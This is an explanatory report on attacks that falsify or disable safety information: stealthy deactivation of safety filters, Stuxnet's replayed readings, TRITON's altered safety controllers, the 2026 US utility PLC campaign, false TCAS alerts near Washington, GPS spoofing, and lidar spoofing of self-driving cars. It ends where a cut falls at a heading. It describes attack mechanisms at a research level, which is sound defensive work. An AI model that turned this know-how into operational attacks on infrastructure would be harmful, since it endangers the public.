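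These calculations assume that the attacker controls every sensor. If the attacker controls only some of them, engineers can use a filter built to tolerate false readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) reports a drone test of one such filter.

### What an attacker would need

The attacks on safety filters described here were simulated on very simple systems. The vehicle moves along a line and has two state variables, while a real car or aircraft has many more and carries several sensors that measure overlapping quantities. Any filter that acts on a wrong estimate can approve a wrong command, however complex the system. But the simulations do not show how quickly an attack would work on a real machine, or whether another safeguard would stop it first.

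The attacker also needs a great deal of access. Arnström and Teixeira assume an attacker who can freely change the readings on their way to the estimator, can calculate the perceived margin, and knows the current estimate, how the estimator weighs its readings and the detector's threshold. Their later paper, *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024), reports a similar result on a simulated pendulum for an attacker who had no prior knowledge of its dynamics, safe set or estimator settings, but still had to observe the system's signals and alter its readings.

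A deactivated filter lets dangerous commands through, but something still has to issue one. Arnström and Teixeira describe deactivation as the first step of a two-part attack, in which the second step is to change the controller's commands. They skipped the second step in their simulation by using a controller that always commanded full acceleration.

The protection this requirement gives depends on the controller. Engineers often add a filter because they expect the controller to issue a dangerous command occasionally, as happened without any attacker in the F-16 whose pilot was unconscious. A controller that uses the same false estimate as the filter may also brake too late on its own. A cautious controller with its own reliable sensors would give an attacker far fewer opportunities, because it would rarely issue a command that the filter needed to block.

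## Have attackers falsified safety information in factories and utilities?

Attackers have falsified safety information in factories and utilities, although few cases are public and the details of most are incomplete. Stuxnet, malware aimed at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, could play recorded normal readings to the plant's operators and its protection system. The TRITON malware, discovered in 2017, altered the controllers meant to shut down a petrochemical plant in an emergency. In 2026, US agencies reported that hackers had manipulated operators' screens at American water, energy and government sites and disabled alarm and shutdown logic.

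### Stuxnet: recorded readings

A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while investigating computers that kept restarting. The malware targeted the plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium gas by spinning it at very high speed. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

An early version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside centrifuges, and later versions changed how fast the centrifuges spun. The security company Symantec reported in 2013 that the early version recorded readings during normal operation and replayed them during an attack. Ralph Langner, an industrial security consultant, described the same mechanism that year in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. According to Langner, the recording lasted 21 seconds and ran in a loop.

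The early version attacked the centrifuges' protection system, which isolated failing centrifuges and relieved excess pressure. Langner found that the plant's own protection program kept running during an attack but received the recorded readings instead of live ones. The control room received them too, so neither the operators nor any alarm software there would have detected the pressure rise.

Stuxnet is the closest real counterpart to the simulated attacks on safety filters, because it fed in false readings at the start of the chain and misled every monitor that relied on them. It also cut the protection program off from the valves, so restoring the true readings would have let the operators see that something was wrong, but would not have been enough to bring back automatic protection.

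Analysts found the replay function in the code. They can only infer from that code what the operators at Natanz saw, because Iran has acknowledged problems with some centrifuges but has published no technical account. The physical effect is also uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Analysts usually link that loss to the later versions, which changed the centrifuges' speed. Symantec could not tell whether the valve attack had ever worked.

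### TRITON: an altered safety controller

The emergency shutdown of a pressurised tank, described earlier, is an example of a safety instrumented system. The controllers in these systems can also stop rotating machinery, or cut off the flow or heating of a gas, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017) by the industrial security company Dragos. TRISIS is another name for TRITON.

The attackers targeted the Triconex, a safety controller made by Schneider Electric. Its three processors run the same logic and vote on each output. If one processor's output differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. This guards against a random fault in one processor, but it would not help if all three ran the same altered logic.

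Attackers used the TRITON malware against safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. TRITON gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have prevented it from shutting the plant down in an emergency.

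The attackers never got that far, because bugs in their malware caused an anomaly that several of the controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. When the US Justice Department announced charges in March 2022, it said there had been two emergency shutdowns. If one followed the June attack, it did not expose the attackers in time to prevent the August attack.

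The FBI's account does not mention false sensor readings or false operator displays. TRITON interfered with a later step, in which the controller compares a reading with its limit and responds. Correct readings do not help if the controller no longer acts on them, as the counterfactual test showed earlier.

The attackers' aim is less certain than their method. The FBI concluded that the malware could have caused serious physical damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe state. In December 2017, Dragos, which had not received the separate files containing the replacement logic, wrote that the exact consequences for safety were unknown.

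Dragos also considered a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on a safety system, since causing one takes much less knowledge than causing physical damage. To cause damage, an attacker has to know where removing the automatic shutdown would let the process run out of control with no other protection to stop it. A shutdown can still be costly, because operators may doubt the reliability of a safety system that trips when nothing is physically wrong and keep the plant idle while they investigate.

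The FBI's description of what TRITON could do deserves more weight because it was written more than four years later, with the results of further investigation. The FBI also reported that the attackers broke into a file server after the August attack to learn how the plant had responded. This suggests they were still interested in the safety system, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to damage the plant, stop production or prepare for a later attack.

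Turning a physical key switch on each controller might have stopped the attackers. The plant had left the switches in the position that permits program changes. Dragos noted that the attackers could not have made arbitrary changes to the logic if the switches had been in the "run" position. In 2026, US agencies advised utilities to take a similar precaution.

### The 2026 campaign: screens, alarms and shutdown logic

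The 2026 campaign reached many more sites, but investigators have published less about what happened at each one. The FBI and five other agencies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), first described it on 7 April in a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The attackers targeted programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves.

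Hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers at water, energy and government sites since at least March. They copied project files, which hold a controller's logic and settings, and manipulated the data on operators' screens. In a few cases, the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial loss. The April findings include no reports of effects on alarms or shutdown logic.

The FBI's updated advisory (2026), published on 22 July, added that the hackers had also changed and deleted control logic, which disabled critical shutdown and alarm functions. Systems could then enter unsafe conditions without alerting operators.

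At one site, the FBI found that the hackers had loaded a replacement project file onto a controller. The file kept the logic for the equipment's ordinary work but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating conditions. Equipment altered this way might appear to work normally until conditions moved outside the safe range.

In April, the agencies had confirmed attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation, but the update reported that by July they had also observed attacks on Schneider Electric and Siemens models. The agencies did not mention a separate safety instrumented system at any site, so the disabled shutdown logic may have been running on the same controllers that ran the ordinary process.

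The agencies did not say what the manipulated screens showed, and an altered screen need not conceal anything. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that in late 2023, an Iranian-linked group called CyberAv3ngers replaced operators' screens with an ideological message. A slogan immediately alerts operators to an attack, whereas a false reading of normal pressure could keep them from noticing one. The 2026 advisory is therefore good evidence that hackers altered screens, but it does not establish that they hid a danger by showing normal values, as Stuxnet could.

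The agencies also did not say how many sites lost their alarms or shutdown logic, whether any of those sites became unsafe, or whether the financial losses came from altered screens or altered logic. CISA (2026) announced the update in milder terms. It described hackers as "attempting to download malicious project files" and did not mention the disabled alarms. The advisory is the better source because it is more specific and describes a malicious file that the FBI analysed.

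Later reports add details but don't independently confirm the most important finding, that hackers rewrote safety logic and degraded alarms. *US warns of active cyber threat targeting critical infrastructure* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal agencies warned in August that hackers were using AI-assisted tools against Siemens controllers. On 30 November, the security company Palo Alto Networks published research on CyberAv3ngers' attacks on the water and energy sectors in the United States and Britain. According to *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026), the company concluded that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety. But IntelFusions reports that Palo Alto Networks cited CISA for the finding about safety logic and alarms. The public evidence for that finding still comes from the US government's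 own investigation.

### Lost information in late July

A wave of attacks that began five days after the update mostly deprived operators of information instead of falsifying it. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued jointly with the Environmental Protection Agency, reported incidents at water utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. The attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it.

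The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) reported that some utilities had told customers to boil their water and some had to run equipment manually for long periods. Attackers hit more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota alone, according to MeriTalk's *CISA urges water utilities to disconnect exposed systems*.

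The FBI did not name the attackers. A memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence that Iran was involved in the Minnesota hacks, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*. The attackers' identity was still uncertain in late August, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

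An operator whose screen stops responding knows something is wrong and can send someone to check the pump, but an operator who sees a false normal reading has no reason to check. The late July attacks still caused physical harm, so an attacker can disrupt a water supply without convincingly faking its readings.

At least one organisation also found altered control logic after noticing differences between controllers at several of its sites. The FBI has not said what the altered logic did, so it is unclear whether the incident affected a safety function.

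### Misleading the operator or disabling the shutdown

Attackers can deceive human operators with a false display and remove automatic monitoring by altering the safety controller. The known cases combine these effects in different ways.

| Case | Operators' information | Automatic protection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, early version | Recorded normal readings | Received the same recordings and lost control of the valves | Unclear |
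| TRITON | No falsification reported | Safety controllers altered | Emergency shutdown |
| Campaign in the July 2026 advisory | Screens manipulated and alarms disabled | Shutdown logic disabled | Disruption and financial loss in a few cases |
| Attacks from 27 July 2026 | Monitoring lost | Control logic altered at one organisation or more, effect unknown | Flooding, pressure loss and boil-water notices |

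A calculation shows how much each kind of attack could matter. Suppose the pressure in a tank becomes dangerous, the automatic shutdown fails to respond one time in 100, and the operator fails one time in ten, the rate HSE typically assumes for operators. If either can prevent an accident and their failures are independent, both fail one time in 1,000.

If an attacker makes the display show normal pressure, the operator can't help, and an accident follows one time in 100. If the attacker disables the shutdown but leaves the display and alarms working, an accident follows one time in ten. If the attacker does both, an accident follows every time. The figure for the shutdown is only an illustration, but plants generally install automatic shutdowns because they are more reliable than people, so losing the shutdown usually removes more protection than losing the operator.

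The two monitors may not be independent. Operators often learn of a problem from a controller's alarm, so an attacker who alters that controller can disable the shutdown and also leave the operator uninformed. The July advisory describes this combination, so its finding about alarm and shutdown logic is more serious than its finding about screens.

The two kinds of attack also differ in when they cause harm. A false display is dangerous only while it hides a real danger, so the attacker usually has to create that danger at the same time. A disabled shutdown system can go unnoticed for months and then fail to respond to an ordinary fault. The attacker does not have to cause that fault, but an attacker who waits for one cannot choose when it happens.

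A false display and a disabled shutdown require different checks. A worker can expose a false display by reading a mechanical pressure gauge on the tank. The gauge would not reveal a disabled shutdown, because the pressure may be normal until an emergency. To find that problem, engineers have to test the shutdown or compare the controller's logic with a trusted copy. The FBI and its partners recommend such a comparison, and warn utilities to check that their backups do not also contain the malicious logic.

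### Why the public record is incomplete

Investigators found Stuxnet partly because infected computers kept restarting, and TRITON partly because its bugs shut down the plant. A better-made attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. For example, if false readings hid a gradual rise in pressure until a machine broke, its owner might blame ordinary wear. The known cases may therefore overrepresent attacks that went wrong.

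Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks they do find. Dragos discovered TRITON in mid-November 2017 and told its customers and the US government, but waited until the news was public before publishing its own report. Its policy is never to be the first to identify a new industrial threat publicly, because it wants operators to have time to respond without public attention and fears sensational coverage. This policy is reasonable for protecting plants, but it means outsiders learn of some attacks late and may never learn of others.

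Some utilities may not know that their equipment is exposed. CISA warned that attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that operators, vendors or contractors had installed and utilities may never have documented. Even a water company with good security practices could miss such a connection in routine checks.

In late August 2026, CISA announced that it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in July, the first federal figure for a wave of attacks previously reported state by state, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. These figures don't give a reliable attack rate, because CISA counted only the activity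 it observed. The count also includes targeting of any kind, so it does not show how many utilities received false safety information.

Public reporting can also exaggerate the problem. Several articles may repeat a single government finding, as with the disabled alarms, and look like independent confirmation. Security companies produce much of the research, and they also sell protection against the attacks they describe. The public cases show that attackers can interfere with safety information in working plants, but for these reasons they cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

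## What harm do false alarms do in aviation?

False alarms in aviation have led crews to abandon landings, climb suddenly without warning controllers, and silence safety equipment they may later need. In the best-documented cases, the equipment warns of an imminent crash when the aircraft is safe, whereas the main worry in the factory and utility cases was an attacker who hides a danger or disables the response to it.

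Most of these alarms come from two systems. TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, warns of other aircraft, and the terrain warning system warns of the ground. An attacker can set off either system without breaking into it, because both rely on radio signals from outside the aircraft.

### Two warnings that pilots obey at once

TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It also measures each aircraft's distance and direction, so it can track surrounding traffic without help from the ground. Every aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats must carry it, according to CASD Lab, an Italian research group.

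The system gives two levels of alert. A traffic advisory warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. A resolution advisory is an order to climb or descend, which the crew must obey immediately, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do something else.

This rule exists because TCAS is the last defence against a collision. By the time it issues an order, the controller and both crews have usually missed the danger, and there is no time to discuss it. TCAS also coordinates its orders when two equipped aircraft are at risk of colliding, so that one climbs and the other descends. A pilot who followed the controller instead could fly into the path of the other aircraft. If the other aircraft has only an older type of transponder, TCAS selects the manoeuvre without this coordination.

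The terrain warning system (TAWS or EGPWS) compares the aircraft's estimated position with a stored map. Its "pull up" warning also requires immediate action. In cloud or darkness, the crew cannot see a mountain ahead, and they get closer to the mountain while they check the warning.

Obeying an alarm before questioning it is sensible when false alarms are rare, but it also lets anyone who can trigger an alarm make a well-trained crew change course.

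### The Washington alerts

On the morning of 1 March 2025, aircraft approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport began receiving warnings about traffic that nobody could find. Just over a month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the events from recordings of pilots and controllers and from data that the aircraft broadcast. The alerts continued for just over three hours. Eight aircraft received resolution advisories and two more received only traffic advisories. Three of the eight broke off their landings and climbed away, a manoeuvre called a go-around.

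An aircraft that receives a resolution advisory automatically broadcasts details of the threat, and the eight aircraft sent 110 of these messages. In 106 of them, the intruder's altitude was 2,300 feet. The other four gave 2,500 feet, but all came from one aircraft and were probably transmission errors. These altitudes assume a standard air pressure. Correcting for the pressure that day puts the intruder at roughly 1,950 feet. The pilots reported being at about 1,200 feet, so the intruder was above them and TCAS ordered them to descend. The median distance to the intruder was 370 metres.

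During a false TCAS alert, one crew told controllers that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). Controllers had nothing on their radar, and no pilot saw such an object, even though at least two flights were cleared for an approach that requires three miles of visibility.

The Washington alerts caused disruption and some added risk, but no known collision or near miss. The flight operations group OPSGROUP reported that the crews followed their procedures and no aircraft came too close to another. But six of the incidents happened within eleven minutes, so controllers had to deal with several unexpected manoeuvres almost at once. Controllers cannot overrule a resolution advisory, and an aircraft at 1,200 feet has little height to spare when it is told to descend. Longo and colleagues also point to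 earlier cases in which abrupt TCAS manoeuvres injured passengers and crew.

### Locating the source

Longo and colleagues first considered whether the equipment had failed. Bombardier and Embraer had built the aircraft between 2004 and 2021, so it is very unlikely that eight of them would develop the same fault on the same morning and report an intruder at the same altitude. Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, separately ruled out that TCAS had mistaken an aircraft's own signals for another aircraft. It concluded that the intruder might have been airborne, or that a ground transmitter used for testing or spoofing might have created it.

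The reported distances seemed to point to something airborne. If a stationary object had caused the alerts and the distances were true, circles drawn around the aircraft at those distances would all cross at one point. The circles did not, so either the intruder was moving with the traffic or the distances were false.

A real aeroplane or helicopter that close should have been visible. A drone might have been too small to see, but it would have had to follow airliners at a constant altitude and about 80 metres per second, and drones do not normally carry the equipment that TCAS detects. Longo and colleagues therefore concluded that a stationary transmitter on the ground had most likely sent false replies. In a shielded laboratory, they made a false aircraft appear about 1.9 kilometres closer than its source, which shows only that such a transmitter could have caused the alerts.

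To find the transmitter, they used the intruder's direction, which each aircraft included in its broadcasts. A false reply can misstate the distance, but it still arrives from the transmitter's direction. The system's specifications allow errors of up to 27 degrees in the measured direction, and about a third of the directions recorded at Washington were badly wrong. Several alerts together can narrow the search, though no single alert can locate the transmitter.

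Their method, a particle filter, begins by discarding directions that disagree with most of the others. It then scatters a large number of guesses, 1,000 in their simulations, across the area where the first alert suggests the transmitter could be. Each guess i has a weight wᵢ, which the method updates after every further alert:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × L_direction × L_distance.

L_direction is 1 if the guess lies within six degrees of the reported direction, falls as the disagreement grows, and is almost zero beyond 27 degrees. L_distance is 1 if the guess is at a possible distance, allowing for the most a transmitter could have understated its distance, and almost zero otherwise. The method gives less weight to guesses that fit badly and occasionally replaces them with new ones near the guesses that fit well. The result is a map of where the transmitter probably was.

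In simulations of the kind of false signal considered most plausible at Washington, the method's median error in locating the source was 855 metres. The method assumes that the source is stationary. When it was tested on moving sources, the median search area grew from about 5 square kilometres to about 155. If the assumption is wrong, the method should therefore produce a map too vague to use, which is much safer than a precise but wrong location.

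For the Washington alerts, the most likely location was about 900 metres from the centre of P-56B, a small block of restricted airspace near the approach path. The method narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres after two aircraft had received alerts. The second aircraft's encounter came within 40 minutes of the first alert, so investigators could have had an area to search in under an hour.

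That area is only a 33% confidence region, so even if all the assumptions hold, the transmitter is twice as likely to be outside it as inside. A 95% region would be about seven and a half times as large, or 32 square kilometres, under the formula that Longo and colleagues use. They also give P-56B a score of 94.1% by comparing it with a circle of the same size around the most likely location. The score means that P-56B fits the data almost as well as that circle, not that there is a 94.1% probability that the transmitter was in P-56B.

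### Attack, accident or counter-drone equipment?

Longo and colleagues' data support the conclusion that a transmitter on the ground probably sent false replies. The researchers call the evidence for a cyberattack "compelling", but flight data cannot show who operated the transmitter or whether they meant to affect airliners.

At a Senate hearing on 27 March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology. He said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. Asked whether this was correct, the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, replied "Yes, sir, that's correct" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*, 2025).

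Two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave more detail in a letter of 14 April, based on an FAA briefing. The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to prevent interference, but found that the Secret Service had used it outside those terms without notice. The letter lists ten resolution advisories, whereas Longo and colleagues report eight aircraft, but the letter covers the whole first week of March and includes Coast Guard aircraft.

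The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington area on 1 March. This denial does not rule out using the equipment against a suspected drone. The House members had asked whether the activation was a test or a response to a possible threat. The Navy did not respond to FLYING's questions.

Later statements have not settled the matter. In July 2025, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security's counter-drone office told senators that the department had deployed such equipment nearly 1,500 times since 2019 without "significant impacts" on US airspace. His written testimony in *Securing the Skies* (Willoughby, 2025) does not mention the Washington alerts. His claim is hard to reconcile with the FAA's finding, unless the department considers three abandoned landings insignificant or does not accept responsibility for them. When Longo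 and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board had published an explanation.

In February 2026, the FAA briefly closed El Paso airport over safety concerns about tests of an anti-drone laser weapon. In a Reuters report on the closure, *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025*, Shepardson (2026) still attributed the Washington alerts to counter-drone testing, citing the FAA and Cruz.

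Government counter-drone equipment is the best-supported explanation. The FAA measured the radio signals directly, and the location that Longo and colleagues calculated from different data fits its finding. They acknowledge this but add that a hostile state could place a transmitter near protected airspace to cast suspicion on the US government, though there is no public evidence that one did.

It is less clear how the equipment produced such a convincing false aircraft. OPSGROUP initially listed reflections, software faults and unintentional radio interference as possible causes, and Cruz also described the interference as inadvertent. But an accidental cause would have to produce an intruder that stayed at the same altitude for three hours. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system could, in principle, create false traffic on purpose to keep aircraft out of a protected area.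 The public evidence does not show whether this one was designed to do this.

### What the TCAS advisory got wrong

Less than six weeks before the Washington alerts, CISA published an advisory on the false-aircraft flaw in TCAS described earlier. It did so only after researchers, including Longo, had triggered false alerts in practice. CISA thought attackers were unlikely to exploit the flaw outside a laboratory.

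If a ground transmitter caused the Washington alerts, then false aircraft can disrupt real flights, and CISA overstated how hard it is to meet the physical conditions for an attack. CISA may still have been right about the difficulty for most attackers, because a government agency operating powerful equipment beside an approach path has advantages they lack, including not having to hide.

Longo and colleagues also dispute CISA's statement that no mitigation was available, because their method could help the authorities find a transmitter and switch it off. But the method needs alerts from at least two aircraft, so it cannot protect the first crews affected, and a crew that receives a false order still has to obey it. To make the method more widely useful, they recommend that aircraft broadcast the distance, direction and altitude of every threat, and do so for traffic advisories as well.

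The advisory described a second flaw, in some older equipment, that could let an attacker switch off resolution advisories. CISA rated this flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity and the false-aircraft flaw 6.1, according to OPSGROUP. The higher rating makes sense for a single flight, since a missing resolution advisory could allow a collision, while a false one usually causes an unnecessary manoeuvre. The second flaw is easier to remove than the first because operators can fix it by upgrading their equipment, and there is no indication that anyone has exploited it.

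### False terrain warnings

Interference with satellite navigation affects far more flights than false TCAS traffic does. When a spoofed signal gives an aircraft the wrong position, the terrain warning system may sound a "pull up" alert even though the aircraft is at a safe height. The cockpit map can also jump by miles, and the clocks can show the wrong time.

GPS interference affects about 900 flights a day, according to Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks it (Hunt, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, CNN, 2026). This figure includes jamming as well as spoofing, so it is not a count of false terrain warnings.

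On 3 July 2026, Europe's aviation safety agency issued the fourth revision of its bulletin on interference, which it described as increasingly severe and sophisticated. Alongside the bulletin, EASA (2026) publishes a ranking of the most affected regions. Aircraft broadcast an accuracy rating for their position, and the agency measures the share of aircraft in each region whose rating drops from good to poor. It flags possible spoofing when two successive positions imply a physically impossible speed.

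On 25 November 2026, the list for the previous 30 days contained 49 regions, with Ankara at the top and ten flagged for spoofing. The list for the previous week contained 43 regions, six of them flagged. The affected airspace stretched from the Baltic to Myanmar. The lists help crews plan routes, but they do not show how often a terrain warning sounded or what the pilots did next.

Reports from crews can fill some of that gap, and the kinds of event that EASA wants airlines to report show what can go wrong. In one, the crew responds to a false terrain warning by climbing rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. The climb could take the aircraft towards traffic above it. The crew would then depend on TCAS to prevent a collision, because the false alarm would have removed the protection that controllers normally provide.

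Satellite navigation may also fail to recover within a reasonable time after the aircraft leaves the affected area. Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told Hunt that terrain warning systems should stop retaining spoofed information. The international pilots' federation recommends resetting the equipment on the ground after any flight that may have met interference. Under the counterfactual test, true signals from the start would have prevented the false warnings, but restoring true signals halfway through the flight may not end the warnings.

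Crews sometimes respond to false alarms by silencing the warning. An airline pilot who spoke to Hunt anonymously described sometimes having to use the terrain inhibit switch to stop the alarms. This may be the right decision at cruising altitude, where there is no terrain to hit. But if the crew forget to restore the system before they descend, or it has not recovered, they approach the ground without a working warning and could miss a real danger.

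Interference can also contribute to an accident without being its main cause. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny in Russia lost GPS, and its crew reported "pull up" warnings near the airport. After two failed attempts to land in fog, they turned back. The aircraft later lost its primary controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board.

Russia's president said in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Figuet and Faragher both believe that the crew would probably have landed at Grozny if GPS had been working. This is plausible, but it concerns the loss of navigation more than the warnings, and the warnings may have been correct.

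People who deal with interference every day are generally less alarmed than these cases might suggest. Figuet calls the risk manageable, and Ron Hay, who leads the pilots' federation, told Hunt it was an operational headache, not something passengers needed to worry about. Pilots can still navigate by radar, inertial instruments and ground beacons. Interference usually causes extra work in the cockpit, delays and longer routes. Finnair, for example, suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 while the airport improved its ground-based landing aids.

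### When airliners are not the target

Most satellite interference comes from armed forces and affiliated groups, which are usually trying to stop drones and missiles. Airliners pick up the interference too because they use the same satellites. If the FAA is right about Washington, the alerts there were also a side effect of defence against drones.

A crew gets the same false warning whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters more to the people trying to prevent the problem. An attacker targeting airliners could study their defences and adapt. Interference aimed at drones tends to stay around conflict zones, so crews can often expect it, and governments can ask their own armed forces for notice. A European action plan published in March 2026 includes coordination with military agencies. Such agreements depend on operators keeping to them, and the FAA found that this had not happened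 at Washington.

Unaimed interference may still do more total harm than a deliberate attack on one airport, because it affects so many flights for so long. Hay's main concern was that pilots were getting used to the interference.

### How false alarms destroy trust

As with the guard classifiers described earlier, an alarm for a rare danger can be mostly wrong even when it seldom sounds. Let p be the share of flights in real danger and f the share of safe flights on which the alarm sounds. If the alarm always sounds in real danger, the chance that any particular alarm is real is

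p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Suppose one flight in 100,000 is in real danger. The table compares two false alarm rates over a million flights. All the figures are illustrative because there is no public count of false terrain warnings.

| | 1 false alarm in 10,000 flights | 1 false alarm in 100 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 9% | About 0.1% |

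The equipment detects every real danger in both cases, but an alarm in the second case is about 90 times less likely to be real.

Even if only 0.1% of alarms are real, a crew with no other information should usually obey them. Suppose that ignoring a real alarm always causes a crash. Ignoring any given alarm would then cause a crash about one time in 1,000, so obeying is safer as long as a needless climb causes a crash less often than that. The rule of immediate obedience therefore becomes doubtful only where sudden climbs are themselves dangerous, as they might be in crowded airspace.

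Pilots, however, learn from their own flights rather than from these averages. At the higher rate, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year hears five false alarms a year and would wait 200 years, on average, for a real one. Nearly all of that pilot's experience suggests that the alarm is wrong. If crews came to ignore one warning in five, two of the ten endangered flights in every million would go unprotected even though the alarm had worked correctly.

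The FAA shares this concern. Its 2026 guide to satellite interference, which Hunt quotes, cautions that trust in cockpit systems "can be difficult to regain" and that mistrust may affect how crews respond to alerts. This prediction is reasonable but tentative. Neither EASA's interference data nor the Washington recordings show how often pilots have ignored a genuine warning because of earlier false ones.

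Crews also have information that the calculation doesn't include. No mountain reaches 35,000 feet, so a terrain warning at that height must be false. A warning in a region without interference is about as believable as it was before spoofing began. The decision is difficult when a crew is descending through cloud towards an airport in a region where spoofing is common, because a false warning is likely, a real one is possible, and the crew may have only seconds to decide which it is.

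## Do laboratory attacks on vehicle sensors work on cars in use?

Some laboratory attacks on vehicle sensors work on a real vehicle in motion, but many fail against newer sensors or commercial cars. Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from a sensor on a car travelling at 60 km/h, and have made a self-driving test vehicle hit a mock car at walking pace. They have not demonstrated a crash at normal road speed, and there appear to be no public reports of malicious attacks of this kind on the road.

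### Phantom obstacles and unseen ones

Cars detect hazards with cameras, radar and lidar. A lidar measures distances by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. Together, these measurements form a three-dimensional "point cloud" of the surroundings. An object detector, usually a neural network, finds cars and pedestrians in the point cloud, and planning software uses those detections to decide whether to brake.

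A phantom obstacle is a false alarm that makes the car brake for something that does not exist, which is known as phantom braking. The vehicle behind may then hit the car. If the car fails to detect a real obstacle or sign, it may hit a pedestrian or drive through a junction without stopping. A pilot decides whether to act on a false terrain warning, but a self-driving car can brake for a phantom obstacle without a person's approval.

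Missing a real obstacle is usually more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there, but it is also harder for an attacker to cause. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues observed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025) that a phantom may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few scans, whereas an attacker must keep a real object hidden for many scans in a row.

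University of Florida researchers found that thermal cameras, used in some vehicles and drones, are also at risk because heat sources can make them show phantom obstacles, according to heise online's *Study*. But most of the detailed comparisons concern lidar and traffic-sign cameras.

### Newer lidars and object tracking

For years, nearly all published lidar attacks targeted the same early model. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested nine models in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) and found that an attacker could create a precisely shaped phantom only on the early model. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, and some add a "fingerprint" that helps them recognise their own reflections. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also make spoofing harder.

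Imprecise phantoms can still fool some detectors. In simulated attacks on five lidars with randomised timing, average success ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the data used to train each version of the detector. The two most easily fooled versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points. That sensitivity also made it harder to hide real cars from them than from the versions that ignored most phantoms. Training data can therefore set the balance between false alarms and missed dangers, much as a threshold does.

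Hiding objects still worked on several newer lidars. To see whether this would cause crashes, the researchers simulated a car running Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, as it approached a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a collision, depending on how far away the car was when the other vehicle disappeared from its lidar.

| Simulated lidar | Hidden from 10 m | Hidden from 15 m | Hidden from 20 m |
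|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Newer model with randomised timing | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Newer model with pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack that began at 10 metres was probably too late, because the car had already detected the obstacle and started to brake. The result for the fingerprinting lidar is more surprising, because the same attack had fooled a detector up to 32% of the time in tests of the detector alone. The researchers think object tracking explains the difference. A tracker links detections from one scan to the next, so it can retain an object that briefly goes undetected.

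Tracking objects across scans can make up for many missed detections. Suppose a lidar scans ten times a second and the detector misses a car in 32% of scans, independently each time. The chance of missing it for a full second is 0.32¹⁰, or about one in 90,000. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but a tracker that kept objects in memory for a second would still cover most gaps between detections. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which even attacks that caused more than 70% misdetection could have no effect on the vehicle once tracking, planning and control were included.

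### Traffic signs on four commercial cars

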